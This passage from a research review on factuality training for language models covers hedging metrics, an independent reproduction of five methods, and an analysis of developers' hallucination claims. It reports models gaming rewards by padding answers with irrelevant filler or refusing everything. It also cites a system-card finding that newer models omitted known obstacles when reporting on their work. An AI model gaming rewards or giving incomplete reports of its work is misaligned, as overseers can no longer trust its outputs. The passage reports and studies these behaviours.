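Precision rose on both sets, but the model's confidence became more reliable only on FactBench, where the ranking score rose from 0.541 to 0.667 and the calibration error fell from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, the final model's confidence was less reliable than the original model's by both measures, and the calibration stage mostly repaired damage from the earlier stages. That stage also brought most of the gain in precision on biographies, even though its training pairs differed only in confidence and the reasoning about it. This suggests that much of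 the gain comes from leaving out doubtful claims.

*Only Say What You Know* trains a model to label each step in its chain of thought as reliable or unreliable and then revise its answer accordingly. In the training data, a step is labelled "reliable" if VeriScore finds support for a large enough share of its claims. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or softening claims that depend on unreliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this rewriting raised the factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model first learns to imitate the reasoning, labels and revised answers. In a second stage, it writes its own answers and learns to match a stronger model's word probabilities on them.

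The main measure was an F1@K score, averaged over five sets of questions.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| Abstention training | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| GRPO with a VeriScore reward | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| GRPO with T. Chen's reward | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Labelled reasoning, imitation only | 69.1 | 71.8 |
| With the second stage | 70.6 | – |

The low scores for abstention training are partly due to the measure, which gives a refusal 0 because it contains no supported claims. They still show that forcing a model to either answer or refuse loses information when the model knows part of the answer. The improvement over the GRPO baselines is more informative, although VeriScore both labelled the training data and scored the results. As in CURE, the reader benefits largely because the policy identifies doubtful parts and leaves most of them out. The reader sees hedges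 only on the doubtful parts that remain.

### Useful and blanket hedging

A hedge is useful if it separates doubtful claims from reliable ones. Suppose two models each make 100 claims, of which 75 are true. The first states 70 claims without hedging, and 63 of them are true. It hedges the other 30, and 12 of those are true. The second model hedges all 100. Both have a precision of 75%, but a reader of the first model's text knows which claims to check.

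Calibration error alone would not show this difference. If the second model marked every claim as 75% likely, it would be perfectly calibrated. The table assumes that the first model is equally well calibrated, with 90% confidence in its unhedged claims and 40% in its hedged ones.

| Measure | Selective hedging | Blanket hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
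| Ranking (0.5 is guessing) | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.135 | 0.188 |

To calculate such figures for ordinary prose, an evaluator has to separate each claim from its hedge. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) includes a prompt that has a model return the bare statement and one of 16 expressions from "certain" to "impossible". The evaluator can then check the bare statement as usual and compare the precision of hedged and unhedged claims. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses an open-ended version that also extracts phrases such as "my tentative answer is".

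Counting hedge words is easier but less reliable. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) found a correlation of only 0.55 between the number of hedges and how certain a sentence was in human science writing. For example, a sentence calling for further research into whether a relationship is causal expresses strong doubt without using any of the listed hedges.

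Refusals can be tested similarly, by asking the refused questions again and requiring a guess. T. Chen's policy got 18.0% of all PopQA questions right when it could abstain and 20.6% when it had to answer. Assuming it gave the same answers to the questions it attempted both times, only about 5% of its guesses on the refused questions were right, compared with 40% of its voluntary answers, so the refusals were well chosen. The same test would expose the mathematics model that learned to refuse everything, if the evaluator can still get it to answer.

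## Whether the gains hold up in independent tests and deployed models

Most of the gains described so far were measured by the researchers who designed the methods, and each group chose its own model, questions and checker. Amatya and colleagues, from the company Factiverse and three European universities, tested five methods independently. FLAME and FactAlign train on stored answers, X. Chen's method uses live reinforcement learning on long answers, and KnowRL and FAITH use live reinforcement learning mainly on short questions. Amatya's group first rebuilt each method as its designers had described it, then applied all five to the same model and compared the results on the same questions.

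### Rebuilding the methods

FLAME's designers had released no code, and the released settings for KnowRL and FAITH differed from those in their papers. Amatya and colleagues asked all five groups about such discrepancies, but only FAITH's designers had replied by publication. The table compares the published results with the reproduced ones. Changes without a percent sign are in points.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
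|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography precision compared with standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, F1@100, released Llama-3 8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, F1@100, Gemma 2B trained again | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| X. Chen, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
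| X. Chen, supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH, precision on questions the model should know | +1.2 | +0.3 |

The released FactAlign model is the best evidence that factuality training can work. On 190 prompts, it made 12.0 unsupported claims and 32.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 14.7 and 30.5 for the model it started from. The gain was similar when the checker searched Wikipedia instead of the web. But Amatya and colleagues could not produce such a model when they trained Gemma 2B. They left out the general preference data that FactAlign also uses, and the model's score fell. FactAlign's designers had also seen a slight fall without those data.

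In an independent test, FLAME kept about half of its advantage in precision but was no longer as helpful as the standard model. Much of the loss may have come before the preference training. After imitation training alone, the factuality-aware version won 19.3% of comparisons against the fully trained standard model, while the standard version won 26.1% against the same model. The researchers also had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and use a newer judge, so they could not isolate the cause.

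KnowRL's published gain was reproduced, but only because its accuracy measure leaves out refusals. Of 500 questions, the original model attempted 449 and got nine right (2.0% of attempts), while the trained model attempted 35 and got two right (5.7%). Training also cut wrong answers from 440 to 33, which is useful to someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. However, it did not add to the model's knowledge, and it reduced the number of correct answers.

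FAITH had the opposite problem. Its estimate of what the model knew was informative, but the trained model almost never refused to answer. The model was right more than twice as often on questions the estimator classed as known as on those it classed as unknown, and the estimator classed between 17% and 56% of questions as unknown, depending on the dataset. The comparison in the table leaves out FAITH's final retrieval stage because the researchers lacked the data and settings for it. FAITH's designers had reported an average gain of about ten points with that stage included.

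### One model, four tests

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues used every method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. They trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and kept the rest of the model fixed. They used VeriScore to check the long answers, which were biographies and responses to the factual instructions in Alpaca-Fact.

The table shows results before and after a relevance filter, in which a language model classifies each claim by whether it addresses the prompt. Precision is calculated for each answer and then averaged, so it differs from total supported claims divided by total claims.

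| Model | Claims per biography | Supported | Biography precision | After filter | Biography F1@20 after filter | Alpaca-Fact precision | After filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 | 58.2% | 47.1% |
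| X. Chen | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's. One of them, FAITH's biography precision after filtering, means little because FAITH's biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. FAITH's low precision on Alpaca-Fact is just as uninformative, because most of its answers there contained no claim and the researchers scored those answers as zero. Excluding them would have raised its precision to 78.1%.

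The other is the gain of 0.017 in F1@20 for X. Chen's method, also after filtering. This gain depends on K, which the researchers took from an earlier pool of answers. If their final run of X. Chen's method is added to the pool, K rises to 23 and the gain is no longer significant.

Reinforcement learning may not have caused this small gain. Before filtering, the untrained model had an F1@20 of 0.370. X. Chen's method reached 0.394 after imitation alone, then fell to 0.383 after reinforcement learning. The final training stage of the other methods also changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. Live and stored training therefore performed about equally well, but both had little effect, which limits the comparison.

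GPT-4o graded the answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 from TruthfulQA. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Refused | TruthfulQA: right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 10.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 45.4% | 11.1% |
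| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 47.3% | 12.4% |
| X. Chen | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 40.1% | 36.8% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 80.1% | 2.9% |

X. Chen's method more than tripled the wrong answers on SimpleQA, where the model usually refused to answer before training. The increase came from imitation training rather than the reward, because the model scored almost the same after imitation alone. It imitated detailed answers to open questions and seems to have learned to answer even when it knew too little. FLAME had a small effect in the other direction, with about a quarter fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones.

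The choice of judge also matters for short answers. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades changed, but X. Chen's method and FAITH still had large losses.

### Filler, format and brevity

Amatya and colleagues attribute much of the failure to rewards that can rise without answers becoming more truthful or relevant. For example, when they asked a model trained with X. Chen's method about the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it might have no information on him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three well-known designers. The factual part of its reward was 0.93 out of 1. The relevance part could have added at most 0.1, so losing it reduced the total reward only slightly.

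Such filler claims appeared in about two fifths of biographies from every method that wrote long answers. Adding them clearly raises the reward, but the study doesn't show that training made them more common. X. Chen's method had the smallest share, 36%. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from each of its biographies, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, the averages were 4.4 for X. Chen's method and 4.0 for the untrained model. X. Chen's own, much longer runs provide better evidence that this reward trains models to pad their answers.

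The filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, again excluding FAITH. The size of these drops suggests that irrelevant claims stay in the total but count as unsupported, like false claims. A larger drop on Alpaca-Fact makes sense because instructions often ask for something narrow, while almost any fact about a person belongs in a biography. The true drops are probably smaller, since the human audit confirmed only 55% of the filter's "irrelevant" labels. The filter also lowers the untrained model's score, so it corrects the absolute figures more than it changes which method looks best.

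Rewards designed for short answers fail on long ones in different ways. KnowRL's reward has three parts, but only the judge's verdict still works on open questions. The model never writes the tags that the format check expects, and the factual check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which an open question does not supply. FAITH's reward model was trained on labels that mark an answer correct if it contains the reference answer or is part of it. This can reward incomplete answers, but FAITH's training examples better explain its short answers, because biographies had already shrunk to three words after the model was trained to imitate those examples.

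The researchers also used each method's reward to score the other methods' answers. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own, after an adjustment for length. X. Chen's reward strongly favored answers from its own method, but only because the other methods' answers all failed its format check and received −1. The models that wrote them had never learned the format, so this comparison provides little evidence of how well the reward measures factual accuracy.

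### Weighing the negative result

The common benchmark was sensitive enough to detect a gain of 0.017 in F1, so it would almost certainly have detected improvements as large as the twenty points X. Chen and colleagues reported. It matters more whether the five methods were tested fairly.

Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the gain from X. Chen's method in a much smaller run. They trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, with small adapters and two or three GPUs instead of 40. The average reward was 0.704 in the first 80 steps and 0.718 in the last 80, a negligible change compared with the variation between batches. They had predicted that the gain would be far below the published one, and they say that their run tests a tenth of the training budget, not the method itself.

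Short reinforcement learning training cannot explain one discrepancy, which appears at the earlier imitation stage. In X. Chen's experiments, imitation alone raised average precision by about eleven points. Amatya's team used the same 3,000 released examples, but precision after imitation was almost unchanged, at 35.3% for biographies and 61.6% for Alpaca-Fact. The discrepancy might come from the use of adapters, or from differences in how the two groups prompted the model and ran VeriScore.

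FLAME was also at a disadvantage on the common benchmark. It is supposed to train a model on that model's own answers, but the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on reused answers from Llama-2 70B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had also already gone through instruction training, and FLAME is meant to limit the damage from that training. KnowRL and FAITH used short questions with known answers for training, so their poor results on biographies do not show that they fail at their original task. The researchers ran the training for each method only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

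In the VeriScore baseline that T. Chen and colleagues trained, much longer training with such a reward cut Qwen3-8B's average hallucination rate by about a third but clearly lowered answer quality. The checker scored 128,000 answers in that run, compared with only about 1,600 in Amatya's, assuming each step of Amatya's run used one question with four answers.

This result is fairly credible because the VeriScore reward competed with T. Chen's own method, so the researchers had no reason to exaggerate its benefits. But it is not a reproduction of X. Chen's results, since the model was different and the reward had no relevance term. The gain may also partly reflect VeriScore's mistakes, since both the reward and the test used VeriScore.

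In *Only Say What You Know*, both a VeriScore reward and T. Chen's reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1@K but hardly changed Qwen3-8B's, perhaps because F1@K also measures detail. Together, these experiments suggest that claim-based rewards can reduce unsupported claims, but not reliably across models or with little training. The reproduction gives strong reason not to assume that a published gain will carry over to a new model and test, but it is weaker evidence against the methods at full scale, which other researchers have not yet tested under common conditions.

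### What developers report about deployed models

Companies with far larger training budgets report that their newest models make fewer factual errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company tests this by collecting ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, then having the new model answer. It measures how often the new answers contain any error and how often they repeat the flagged one.

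In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on this test and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a larger improvement for the next flagship. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason. OpenAI used the test again in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two cheaper models.

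The test uses conversations that users had flagged for errors, so its error rates are much higher than those in ordinary use, as OpenAI points out. This selection can also favor new models. If two models are equally accurate but make different mistakes, the second will look better on conversations chosen for the first one's mistakes. The size of this effect depends on which earlier models produced the flagged conversations, which OpenAI doesn't specify. The test also misses errors that no user noticed, and people overlook more errors when a model writes assertively.

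A simulated deployment avoids this selection. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last answer with one from the new model, and had another model label the results. Cases of the model concealing its uncertainty fell by about 10% compared with GPT-5.5. Fabricated facts seem to have become more common, although OpenAI says their overall rate is very low and the labels for this category are imprecise. Results on flagged conversations may therefore differ from results on ordinary ones.

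The most specific recent figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluation of its August update to GPT-5.6 Sol. Van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI had also tuned the update to give shorter and more direct answers.

Shorter answers alone can produce much of this gain. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, about 45% of answers with 30 claims contain an error, but only 18% of answers with ten claims do. Cutting answers from 30 claims to ten therefore reduces the share with an error by 60%, without changing the hallucination rate per claim. We can't tell how much of the 68% comes from brevity without knowing how many claims each model made.

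OpenAI's health tests give a rough idea of how long the models' answers are. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,764 characters, 24% fewer than GPT-5.5's, so brevity may explain part of its slight improvement in factuality. Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters, about the same as Sol's. If its other answers were also similar in length, brevity cannot explain its larger improvement. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length because longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria. It mentions no such adjustment for hallucination rates, although longer answers also have more chances to contain an error.

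Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reports that benchmarks ranked Google's model as the least likely to hallucinate. As with other companies' models, it is unclear what training produced this result. The released KnowRL model also shows that a model can make few errors simply by refusing to answer.

### Why the improvements cannot be attributed to claim checking

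The training sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards say that reinforcement learning teaches the models to reason, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. They do not mention a reward for checked claims, and the sections on hallucinations do not explain the improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* states that the company trained these two models with methods similar to Astra's. It credits those methods with advances in factuality, among other things, but does not identify which part of the training was responsible.

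OpenAI may well use claim-based rewards without saying so, since companies have good reasons not to publish their training methods. But several other changes could produce more accurate answers. A larger model can store more facts, and OpenAI found that its larger models tended to do better on the flagged conversations. Better training data, longer reasoning, web search and more frequent refusals could have similar effects. In its descriptions of the test, OpenAI does not say whether the models could search the web or how often they declined to answer.

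Newer models also show why a factuality score cannot be used as a measure of honesty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the seven main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), none of which concerns hallucination rates. One is that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A checker that only verifies the claims in such a report could give it a perfect score despite the omission.

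To show that a claim-checking reward reduced errors, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in that reward. It would also have to publish each copy's refusal rate, the number of correct and false claims per answer, and the evidence used to check the claims. Academic researchers have run such comparisons on small models, but OpenAI's published results compare successive products that differ in many ways.
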